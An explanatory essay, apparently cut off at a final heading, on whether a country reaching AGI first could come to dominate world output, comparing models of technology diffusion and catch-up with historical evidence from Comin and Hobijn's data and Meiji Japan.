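# How fast technology would spread between countries after AGI, and how hard that would be to block

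## What is uncertain, and why could it decide which country dominates world output?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people do. Some economists think it would speed up economic growth, perhaps enormously. If so, the first country to reach AGI might pull further ahead every year, until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Other countries could prevent this by copying its technology, but nobody knows how fast they would copy it or how hard it would be for a government to stop them. Forecasts of which country ends up with most of the world economy depend heavily on both.

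Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology from the country that developed it to other countries, through trade, publication, imitation, migration and theft. Adoption is the spread of a technology within one economy once people there can get it. The economics blog ChatGDP gives the example of a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time. The technology has therefore diffused to Benin, but its productive adoption there has barely begun. Poor countries still use such models less than rich ones, and using them for advice on crypto trading adds little to Benin's output.

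A country behind the technological frontier can grow faster than the leader because it can use what others have already invented. Economists call this catch-up growth. Japan and China managed it in the twentieth century, but it is not automatic. By ChatGDP's figures, output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

### Why AGI might make growth accelerate

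Output in industrial economies has grown roughly exponentially, rising by a similar percentage each year and doubling about every 30 years. In superexponential growth, the percentage itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that steady exponential growth is a recent anomaly. World growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to rule out another acceleration.

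The case for a new acceleration starts from a bottleneck. A business with money to invest can buy more machines, but it cannot order more people into existence, and most machines are of little use without people. AGI would change this, because output could then pay for more AI and robot labour, which would make more output, which would pay for more labour again. In the simplest version that Trammell and Korinek analyse, machines can replace workers completely and output is

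Y = AK + BL

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, B is the productivity of a worker, and A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed, output grows exponentially, possibly very fast. If A rises because machines keep improving, growth becomes superexponential. For example, the number of machines might double in the first year, triple in the second, and so on.

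This loop requires physical work, such as digging, welding and assembly, as well as cognitive work. Forecasts differ greatly depending on which kind of work the forecaster has in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task.

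Natural resources could also limit growth. Trammell and Korinek find that when production needs something in fixed supply, such as land, growth can settle at a constant rate instead of accelerating forever. But if land earns 5% of income, that rate would still be more than ten times the rate before automation.

Research adds another feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which output in the model becomes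 infinite. No real economy could do that, so the result is best read as growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

### Why many economists doubt it

Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate much, mainly because they think some bottlenecks will survive. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to get done. If people still do some of them slowly, unlimited output from the rest adds little. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert (Jones, 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to decades of American data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer sector,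 where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public and forecasters with strong track records. The median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year in every group. When asked to suppose that by 2030 AI would surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, the economists still forecast growth of only 3.5% in 2050. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would come, so rapid progress in AI would not by itself settle the argument.

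In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are very optimistic about what AI systems will be able to do, and they accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth. They still regard 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, because an explosion requires several things to hold at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and consumers who keep spending on whatever gets automated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said growth could reach 10–15%. Anthropic's research institute has published a wider range in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The mildest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to American growth by 2030, and the most extreme takes it to 15% a year. The paper assigns no probabilities to these scenarios and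 leaves out advances in robotics.

Debate has not led the camps to agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked expert forecasters and AI specialists for the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the forecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5% after the groups exchanged arguments, while the AI specialists' median stayed at 25%. A smaller group then spent two months studying each other's reasoning but still did not converge.

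Part of this dispute is about dates. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes once the last weak links disappear, which is close to what AGI with capable robots would mean. The survey is harder for believers in acceleration to dismiss, because its fast scenario comes near to AGI and the economists barely changed their forecasts. But that scenario covers only "most tasks", and on the weak-links view the remaining tasks hold growth down. An economy without human bottlenecks has never existed, so there is no direct evidence of how one would grow. What follows therefore matters much more if growth accelerates a lot.

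### How a head start could become dominance

Tom Davidson, the first author of the feedback-loop model, worked out what acceleration could mean for rival countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. The essay, which he labels speculative, is about how a country could come to dominate the world without aggression or breaking any international norm. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

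If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of their combined output stay the same. For example, if two countries do not trade or share technology, and one has an economy 50% larger than the other, it will still be 50% larger after a century in which both grow at 3% a year.

The same lead can also be measured in time. At 3% growth, the follower needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. Suppose both countries follow the same accelerating path, with the follower always 14 years behind. Once output on that path doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, or a factor of 128. The leader then produces more than 99% of their combined output, though its head start is still 14 years. ChatGDP compares this to the Tour de France, where riders a fixed time apart spread out along the road once they start downhill.

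Davidson draws his growth curves with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its own output, so bigger economies grow faster. A leader that starts at 3% growth and a follower two-thirds its size, which therefore starts at 2%, show the effect. After 30 years the leader's output has multiplied by 10 and the follower's by 2.5, and the ratio between them has gone from 1.5 to 6. After 33 years it is about 51.

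The key assumption is that each country's growth depends on its own output. If both countries accelerated in the same year and by the same amount, the ratio of their outputs would stay at 1.5 however fast they grew. Davidson's most important objections to his own argument all challenge this assumption.

Trade is one uncertainty. Countries that trade heavily with each other work more like a single economy, so the bigger trading bloc grows faster, not the bigger country. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest, because the rest could trade among themselves as a bloc three times its size. It also could not easily bargain for a larger share, because its share would shrink towards zero if talks failed, according to Forethought's notes to the essay. The argument therefore only works for a country or bloc with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks this is plausible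 for a country that leads on AI, and more so for a group of allies. A leader with more than half could refuse to trade and still come to dominate world output, so it could in principle accept only deals that preserve its lead.

Members of the winning bloc can later use the same strategy against each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can prevent a breakaway.

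Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. In the equations, output is a single quantity, but a real economy needs roads, solar panels, robots and chips, and chipmaking is spread across many countries. A leading country that cut itself off would have to recreate the machines of ASML, the Dutch firm whose equipment prints advanced chips, before it could make more of those chips.

Davidson finds this objection unconvincing. He argues that the loss might be worth bearing. If a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of the total, and it would recover quickly if growth were fast. At today's pace an economy needs nearly 50 years to triple its output, but with output doubling every year it needs about 19 months. The leader might also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell, or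 use the threat of withdrawal to get a favourable deal. But the example of a sudden break assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its former output while the others fell only to half of theirs, the two sides would produce equal amounts. A leader that depended on a few foreign suppliers for its chips would have reason to worry about that.

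### What Davidson says he does not know

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy or steal what the leader had to work hard to discover. Fast copying would shrink the 14-year lag and remove most of the 128-fold gap in output. If output still doubled every two years, a follower two years behind would produce half as much as the leader.

A government could try to block diffusion with export controls, secrecy and limits on sales. Davidson suspects this might be extremely hard, given spies, hackers and foreign buyers who can take a robot apart to see how it works. He expects it to take at least a large government effort, partly because a country's own firms would want to sell abroad. In the essay, which Forethought published, he says he is least certain about how strong and rapid diffusion would be after AGI, how much effort it would take to block, and how much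 effort a country would actually make.

If diffusion is weak, the leading country could pull further ahead without any intervention, so its government's ability and willingness to block diffusion would hardly matter. If diffusion is strong, the outcome depends on whether a government can stop it and is willing to accept the consequences. Davidson tentatively expects a lot of diffusion by default.

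He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would extend today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also make the effort. He remains "pretty unsure" whether diffusion would keep the United States, or a bloc it led, below 90% of world output.

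## How fast must copying be to stop a leader's share from growing?

Whether diffusion could keep a leader's share of output below 90% depends on how long followers take to copy the leader, compared with how long the leader's economy takes to double. Economists have mainly modelled the follower as either staying a fixed time behind or closing a fixed fraction of the gap each year. The two models can look identical at today's growth rates, but their predictions can differ by a factor of millions when growth is very fast.

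### A fixed time behind

The copying lag is the time between the leader's first use of a technology and the follower's use of an equivalent. Suppose two countries of the same size move along the same growth path, and the follower reaches each point on it L years after the leader. If output on that stretch of the path doubles every D years, the leader is L/D doublings ahead, so

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(L/D)

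In the comments under his Forethought essay, Davidson discussed whether a single AI company could outgrow the world after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software and each improvement speeds up the next. He thought the most plausible scenarios might involve a lead of about six months and a stock of robots that doubles about every month. In the essay itself, he estimated that physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI. The table applies a six-month lag to these and other doubling times.

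| Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Leader's output ÷ follower's | Leader's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.02 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 | 98.5% |

At today's growth rates, a six-month lag would barely show in the output figures. If output doubled every month, the same lag would leave the follower with 1.5% of the two countries' combined output. The leader's share passes 90% once the doubling time falls below about two months. Robots are only one part of an economy, so total output might double more slowly than the number of robots. The table also assumes countries of equal size. If the leader would produce twice as much as the follower with the same technology, every ratio in the third column doubles.

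A follower can stay a constant number of years behind the leader without copying. In Davidson's example of two isolated economies, the follower stays about 17 years behind on the same growth path, while the leader's output rises from 1.5 to 51 times the follower's. Copying helps the follower's share only if it shortens this lag, and to hold that share steady while growth accelerates, copying has to keep shortening the lag.

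In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) works through a case where growth in the richest economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, as machines take over every task, and then levels off. Developing countries get the same boost ten years later. This lag is mostly in adoption, but the arithmetic is the same for a lag in copying. He compares a developing economy that has this delay with an identical one that doesn't. The logarithm of the ratio between their incomes is the extra growth that the boost gave the economy without the delay over the past ten years. Once the boost has been at its full 16 percentage points for ten years, that total is 1.6, which makes the economy without the delay about five times richer.

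The ratio between the two economies keeps rising until year 25, ten years after growth at the frontier stops accelerating, because the late economy is still on the slower part of the path. After that, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at five.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the blog post that accompanies the model, describes several ways the gap could then develop. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens very rapidly. If the boost is temporary, the late economy grows fast after the frontier has slowed down, and the gap closes. Davidson likewise expects a leader to lose its advantage eventually, when it reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. In the Forethought essay, he argues that the leader could avoid this by using its temporary lead to take control of new resources, above all the solar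 energy that misses the Earth.

### How quickly the lag would have to shrink

Since the ratio depends only on L/D, the leader's share stays constant only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. A leader stays at 60% of the pair's output if the lag is about 0.58 of a doubling time. That is 17.5 years if output doubles every 30 years, seven months if it doubles every year, and 18 days if it doubles every month. Holding the leader at 90% is much easier because the follower can be just over three doublings behind, but if output doubles every month, the follower must still copy everything within about three months.

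If the leader's growth is speeding up, a follower has to move along the leader's path faster than the leader did to keep its share. Suppose the leader is growing at 10% a year, and grew at 5% when it was where the follower is now. If the follower repeats the leader's steps at the original pace, it will grow at 5% and its share will fall. To grow at 10%, it has to get through two years of the leader's history every year, which shortens its lag by a year each year.

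Whether copying would speed up this much after AGI is an empirical question, but lags could shrink automatically if machine costs fell faster. Latham-Proença assumes that firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. On that assumption, a country whose ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times the frontier's would automate each task about ten years late if machine costs halved every three years, but only a little over three years late if they halved every year.

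### Closing a share of the gap

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started with a fixed lag too. They were interested in education, and cited evidence that better-educated American farmers took up productive innovations earlier. In their first model, the lag between the invention of a technique and its use depends only on how educated managers are. They found this unsatisfactory, because people should adopt new techniques faster when there is more to gain from them. Their second model is

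dA/dt = φ(T − A)

Here A is the level of technology in use, T is the level that would be in use if diffusion were instantaneous, and φ is the fraction of the gap that closes each year. φ rises with education. In the original paper, T is the stock of available techniques and does not belong to any country. Applying the model to two countries requires treating the leader's technology as T and the follower's as A.

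Suppose the leader's technology grows at a steady rate g. If the follower is growing more slowly than that, the gap widens, which gives it more to copy and speeds it up. If it is growing faster, the gap narrows and it slows down. Eventually both grow at g. The follower's technology then increases by gA each year, so gA = φ(T − A), and rearranging gives

T/A = 1 + g/φ

If the follower closes 4% of the technology gap each year and the frontier grows at 2% a year, the leader's technology settles at 1.5 times the follower's. If the frontier instead grows at 100% a year, compounded continuously (doubling about every eight months), the ratio settles at 26. If the two countries are otherwise alike and output is proportional to technology, the leader's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 96%.

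With growth of 100% a year, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to nearly 4 after one year, 15 after three years and 24 after five.

In this model, raising growth from 2% to 100% a year cuts the follower's lag from about 20 years to a little over three. That is a factor of six, while the doubling time falls by a factor of 50. To keep the ratio at 1.5, φ would have to rise in proportion to growth, from 4% to 200% a year. At 4%, a follower would take 17 years to close half the gap to a frontier that stood still, and at 200% it would take about four months.

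Even so, the follower does far better in the Nelson–Phelps model than with a fixed lag. If the follower stayed 20 years behind a frontier growing at 100% a year, the leader's technology level would be about 640 million times the follower's, compared with 26 times in the Nelson–Phelps model. Both models give a ratio of 1.5 at 2% growth, so data from a period of steady growth cannot easily show which would hold after an acceleration.

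The difference arises because a follower in the Nelson–Phelps model always grows faster the further behind it is. If its technology is 26 times worse than the leader's, that technology doubles every eight months purely through copying. That seems optimistic. Nelson and Phelps, who described their models as "excessively simple", held φ fixed as long as education did not change. But a country needs skills, firms, machines and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere, which economists call its absorptive capacity, and a country that far behind might not have enough of them. In that case φ would fall as the gap grew, and the leader could pull away indefinitely. AI might also supply some of the missing skills, which would raise φ.

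In other growth models too, copying can keep countries growing at the same rate without making them equal. *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion* (1994) models research in many countries at once, and finds that all of them eventually grow at the same rate, while the speed at which each one adopts inventions determines its productivity rank. That result is for steady growth. If growth at the frontier keeps accelerating, the ratio 1 + g/φ keeps rising and the follower's share keeps falling, unless φ rises as fast as g.

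In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model (*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, 1997), followers catch up because copying is cheaper than inventing, though only "over some range". Copying tends to get more expensive as a follower runs out of things to copy, so the follower's growth slows as it approaches the leader. The last part of the gap is therefore the hardest to close, which matters a lot when growth is fast, because even a short lag can then contain several doublings.

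Cheap copying may also slow the leader's innovation. Barro and Sala-i-Martin find that when intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. If the leader invented more slowly, world output would be smaller, but followers would have a larger share of it. It is unclear how much this would matter after AGI, since a government that wanted to dominate world output might pay for the research anyway.

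### Adding the follower's own research

In the Nelson–Phelps model, the follower only copies and invents nothing, which poorly describes a rival with its own AI industry. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that both copies and invents. Gan studies whether two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI, and so needs to estimate how quickly a follower would catch up with a leader that had stopped.

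Gan measures AI capability on a scale where 0 is a system that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month,

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is the spread of algorithms from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips and as its AI systems become better at helping with research.

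The catch-up time is easiest to derive if own research instead runs at a constant speed a. Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap G then shrinks at the rate a + δG, and solving that equation gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

Setting this to zero gives the number of months the follower needs:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's copying to its own research at the moment the leader halts. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind needs more than six months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes, and near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research. The more it relied on copying before the halt, the longer catching up takes relative to the original lag.

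Gan uses this to work out how much the follower relies on copying. The calibration assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. Both targets come from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. For catch-up to take twice as long as the original lag, u has to be about 3.9 in the simple version, which means that copying supplied about 80% of the follower's progress. In the full model, the fitted value of δ is 10.6% a month, and diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. (Putting the full model's values into the simple formula gives about 16 months instead of 12, because the formula leaves out the acceleration of the follower's own research.)

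The 81% therefore follows from two assumed numbers, as Gan acknowledges, and nobody has measured it. It is also sensitive to those assumptions. If catch-up still takes 12 months, diffusion's share in the simple version is 94% with an original lag of four months and 58% with a lag of eight. Comparing AI models from different countries can help estimate the lag. The catch-up time is much harder to check, because the leader would have to stop advancing.

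The model also covers capability, not output. A follower six months behind in AI might be much further behind in robots and factories, which Gan does not model. A gap on Gan's capability scale is not a gap in the technology of a whole economy, so it would be a mistake to put 10.6% a month into the Nelson–Phelps formula. The resulting ratio, about 1.8 at 100% growth, would be misleadingly reassuring.

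### What cutting diffusion does

Halving δ in Gan's model increases the time the follower needs to catch up with a halted leader from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter increases it to 13.5 months. Gan does not estimate how hard or expensive either measure would be. The paper does not report what happens if diffusion stops completely, but its equation and fitted values imply a catch-up time of about 20 months.

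These look like small gains for such drastic measures. The reason is that the leader is standing still. The follower has a fixed distance to cover, and its own research will get it there before long. A leader that was trying to outgrow its rivals would keep going, and blocking would then matter more. If the leader advances at a steady speed v and the follower's own research runs at a slower steady speed a, the gap in the simple version settles at

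(v − a)/δ

Halving δ doubles this gap. If δ falls to zero, the gap keeps growing for as long as the leader's research is faster. The Nelson–Phelps model behaves similarly. At 100% growth, cutting φ from 4% to 2% a year raises the leader's technology from 26 to 51 times the follower's.

How much a leader gains from blocking also depends on how much research the follower can do alone, which can't be inferred from the length of the lag. Gan considers another follower that is also six months behind but keeps pace entirely through its own research. It needs about half the leader's computing power, and it catches up with a halted leader in six months instead of 12. Blocking diffusion would remove about four-fifths of the initial progress of Gan's main follower, but would not slow this one. Even the main follower depends less on copying as it gets more chips. If both countries pause for two years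 and the follower then secretly restarts, it can close the same gap in capability in 5.7 months.

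## How fast has technology spread between countries in the past?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that over the past two centuries, new technologies took an average of 45 years after their invention to reach a country. The estimate covers 15 technologies, including steamships, telephones and the internet, in 166 countries. Recent inventions have spread much faster than old ones. Even so, poor countries have on average fallen further behind rich ones, largely because they make less use of new technologies once they have them.

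### How long technologies take to arrive

Records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how use of the technology grew afterwards. In their model, use rises steeply at first and then levels off towards a steady trend, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent arrival. In their 2008 draft, they date the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Each date is estimated from the country's whole curve, so a few ships may well have arrived earlier.

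The method gave plausible and precise dates for only about two-thirds of the cases. Some of the rejected estimates put a technology's arrival more than a decade before its invention. The trend over time is clearer. In the draft, the lag between invention and arrival was on average 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was nearly as strong before 1950 as after, so computers and postwar globalisation cannot have started it.

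These lags exaggerate how far followers are behind leaders, because they are measured from invention and leaders are slow to adopt technologies too. The United States took 25 years to adopt the steamship on this measure. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this research to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 56 years for solar power, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954. Countries probably spent most of that time waiting for panels to get cheaper, not for the knowledge to reach them.

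### Arrival and use

A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured the two separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. If a technology arrives 20 years late, the curve of its use shifts 20 years to the right. If it arrives on time but few firms and households take it up, the curve sits lower and stays lower. (Comin and Mestieri call the delay an adoption lag, but in the terms used here it measures diffusion, and the height of the curve measures adoption.)

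The table shows what their fitted trends imply for technologies invented in three different years. "Western" means 17 rich countries, including Japan.

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity of use elsewhere (Western average = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55 |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 37 |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 24 |

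The difference between countries in when technologies arrive almost disappeared, while the gap in how much they use them more than doubled. Both can happen at once because a country counts as having the telephone once its capital has a single exchange, however few people have phones. The figures for intensity of use allow for differences in income, so the gap does not just reflect poor countries being able to afford fewer phones. But the figures do not show what causes the gap. Taxes, missing roads, scarce credit and other factors all affect intensity, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to separate them.

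How intensively a country uses a technology matters as much for output as when the technology arrives. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's growth model, using their estimates, reproduces about three-quarters of this increase. In the model, differences in arrival account for half of the widening in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, faster arrival narrowed the income gap, but growing differences in use widened it by more. If intensity of use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

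Another of their simulations resembles the fixed-lag arithmetic, but uses historical numbers. Growth at the frontier jumps from 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, while each group of countries keeps its initial lag and intensity of use. By 2000 the income ratio has grown by a factor of 2.1, almost exactly what 1.8 points of extra growth over 42 years would produce. So in this model, a delay of four decades roughly halved followers' relative income. If growth jumped from 2% to 20% a year, the same delay would divide their relative income by about 2,000.

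Gaps between countries in the use of any one technology close as it ages. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converge by about 4% a year within a typical technology, and that convergence has been three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. The overall gap can still widen because new technologies keep arriving with gaps of their own. The 4% rate is similar to φ in the Nelson–Phelps model, though not strictly the same quantity. The threefold increase is much smaller than the fiftyfold increase a follower would need if frontier growth rose from 2% to 100% a year.

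Arrival and use can also be combined in one lag, the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) measures this lag for ten technologies in 185 countries. The lags were often as long as the countries' lags in income per person. For forecasting shares of output, this combined lag is probably a better guide than the date when the first machine arrived.

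The gap in use may have started to close. Fink and colleagues find convergence for technologies invented since 1990, but their data cover only three of these, all generations of mobile network, and count everyone who lives within range of a signal. By that measure, developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than rich ones, so signal coverage is probably a poor measure of use.

### Countries that caught up and countries that did not

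Coefficient Giving illustrates the long divergence with the gap between Britain and Mali, which grew from about 5 times in 1800 to about 25 times today. The 1800 figure is rough because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole. Growth just 0.7 percentage points a year slower in Mali than in Britain is enough to raise the ratio fivefold in about 225 years.

Late arrival explains less and less of such gaps. According to Comin and Hobijn's draft, the telephone reached sub-Saharan Africa ten years later than the average country, and passenger aviation 22 years later. The most recent technologies in the data reached the region only a year or two later than average.

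A country that starts behind can catch up, as Japan did. In 1870 its income per person was 42% of the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by 1980 it was 26% above that average. Steamships reached Japan about as late as they did Latin America, but other nineteenth-century technologies arrived about as early as in the rest of the OECD.

South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew even faster, with income per person rising by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995, enough to multiply it more than sevenfold. They had often adopted technologies invented before 1950 later than sub-Saharan Africa did, but they adopted newer ones about as early as OECD countries. Rich countries have typically grown at about 2% a year, so each year these economies made roughly the progress that had taken rich countries three years.

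China began catching up even later. In 1910, its weaving mills produced 66% as much output per unit of capital as British mills, while Japan's produced 98%. China's rapid growth began only after its economic reforms of the late 1970s.

Countries can lose ground too. Latin America received technologies invented before 1950 sooner than the average country, and later ones later.

### How Japan learned from British industry

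Japan opened to trade in 1858, but 25 years later manufactures still made up only about a quarter of its exports. By the mid-1890s their share was around 60%. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) trace this sudden rise to a government campaign to translate Western technical knowledge into Japanese.

In 1870, 84% of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, according to a search of library catalogues in 33 languages. Only 71 were in Arabic. There were also very few in Japanese, and translating more was difficult because Japanese had no words for many of the machines. A government office called the Institute of Barbarian Books began compiling English–Japanese dictionaries, which gave translators a shared set of terms, such as *denshin* for telegraph, which combines the characters for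 "electric" and "message".

The government also paid for much of the translation. Private publishers had little reason to, since competitors could paraphrase a translation as soon as it came out. Of the translators whom Juhász and colleagues could trace, 74% were government employees. The number of Japanese technical books in the national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890.

Juhász and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing the wording of English technical manuals for each industry with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals closely resembled the patents and charcoal manuals hardly did, which suggests that textile makers had much more to learn from British inventions than charcoal makers did. In Japan, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910 in industries that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure.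 The pattern was weaker in countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages, and it did not hold on average in the remaining countries. In Japan, it appeared only from about 1890, once the books existed.

This is good evidence that access to technical knowledge mattered, but weaker evidence that the books themselves made the difference. The government was also paying for schools and foreign teachers, which would have helped the same industries. The schools could have contributed to the export boom even though most of these reforms came roughly a decade earlier, because children who started school in the 1870s were reaching working age just as the boom began. Juhász and colleagues suggest only that written knowledge may have been necessary, not that it was sufficient.

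### What else catching up required

Some knowledge is tacit, which means it never gets into books and people mostly learn it by working alongside someone who has it. A master spinner, for example, cannot write down every hand movement and may not be aware of them all. One Japanese purchasing agent wanted to bring home both "a dead machine" and "a live machine", by which he meant a foreign instructor. The Japanese government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who provided about 9,500 person-years of training, and it sent students and officials abroad.

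The spread of technology also depended on absorptive capacity, because books and instructors were useful only to people who could understand them. By 1890, 91% of Japanese boys and 72% of girls were enrolled in elementary school. New engineering colleges taught from British manuals and sent students to work in mines and factories. In the 1890s, cotton mills with a college-educated engineer were more productive than mills without one, although better mills may also have found it easier to hire engineers.

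All this required a government that could raise money. Japan paid for much of it with a land tax introduced in 1873, and by 1884 it was collecting eight times as much tax per person as China. Japan spent 11% of its budget on education in 1880. If China had spent as much per person, it would have had almost nothing left for anything else. Officials in postwar South Korea and China who had studied in Japan later adopted similar policies for spreading technical knowledge.

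Trade gave follower countries access to machines and customers, but it was not enough on its own. Japan traded for 25 years before its exports changed. Comin and Mestieri also point out that world trade collapsed with the First World War and did not recover until the 1970s, yet incomes kept diverging throughout.

The role of machinery is harder to isolate. Economists have long disputed whether East Asia grew mainly by using better technology or by investing more and putting more people to work. These explanations overlap, because much new technology is built into new machines. A country that cannot afford the machines may understand a technology and still not use it.

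### What AGI would change

AGI would remove some of these obstacles for any country that had access to it. Translation would cost almost nothing, and AI engineers could make up for a shortage of human ones. Some tacit knowledge might become easy to copy. If a robot learned the spinner's movements, the skill would be stored in software that other robots of the same kind could use.

But a follower country would still need electricity, raw materials, factories, money to build or buy robots, and a government that could raise taxes and keep order. AGI might help with these, but making knowledge easier to absorb would not be enough to supply them. Meiji Japan could also hire British engineers and buy British manuals, whereas a leading country after AGI might try to keep its best systems and robots at home.

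Past rates therefore cannot simply be applied to technology after AGI, and it is unclear whether a forecast should rely on how quickly technologies reached countries or on how intensively countries then used them. If the trends Comin and Mestieri found continued, a technology invented in 2030 would reach the rest of the world only about a year later than Western countries, but the rest of the world would use it only 19% as intensively.

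South Korea's record is just as ambiguous. Growth of 6% a year would be far too slow to keep up with a leader growing at 30%. But if followers could still move through three years of the leader's history every year, as South Korea did, they could grow at 30% too, provided the leader had grown at 10% or more when it was at their current level.

There may also be a limit to how fast a country can absorb technology, however much there is to copy. Gontis and Kolinets (2026), in *A Herding-Based Model of Technological Transfer and Economic Convergence*, use the equation

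growth of follower's productivity = γ(1 − A/T)

where A is the follower's productivity and T is the frontier's. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower that is far enough behind can grow at any speed. Here it can never grow faster than γ. Gontis and Kolinets fitted the equation to 11 Central and Eastern European countries catching up with Germany, and got values of γ from about 9% to 15% a year, including inflation. German productivity grew by just under 4% a year on the same basis, so all 11 could gain on it, and the equation implies that Poland would eventually settle at about 65% of the German level. If the frontier grew by more than 15% a year and γ stayed the same, every one of these countries would fall further and further behind. AGI might raise γ a great deal, but data from a slowly growing frontier cannot show by how much.

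## After AGI, would copying speed up as much as invention?

How much copying sped up would depend mostly on who did it. Tom Davidson has argued about this in public with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They agree that copying could speed up almost as much as invention if followers had AI about as good as the leader's, but probably could not if followers had to rely on human engineers or much weaker AI. The two still disagree about which case is more likely, and about whether the leader could build up its industry before the followers' AI caught up.

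### Leads in ideas and leads in time

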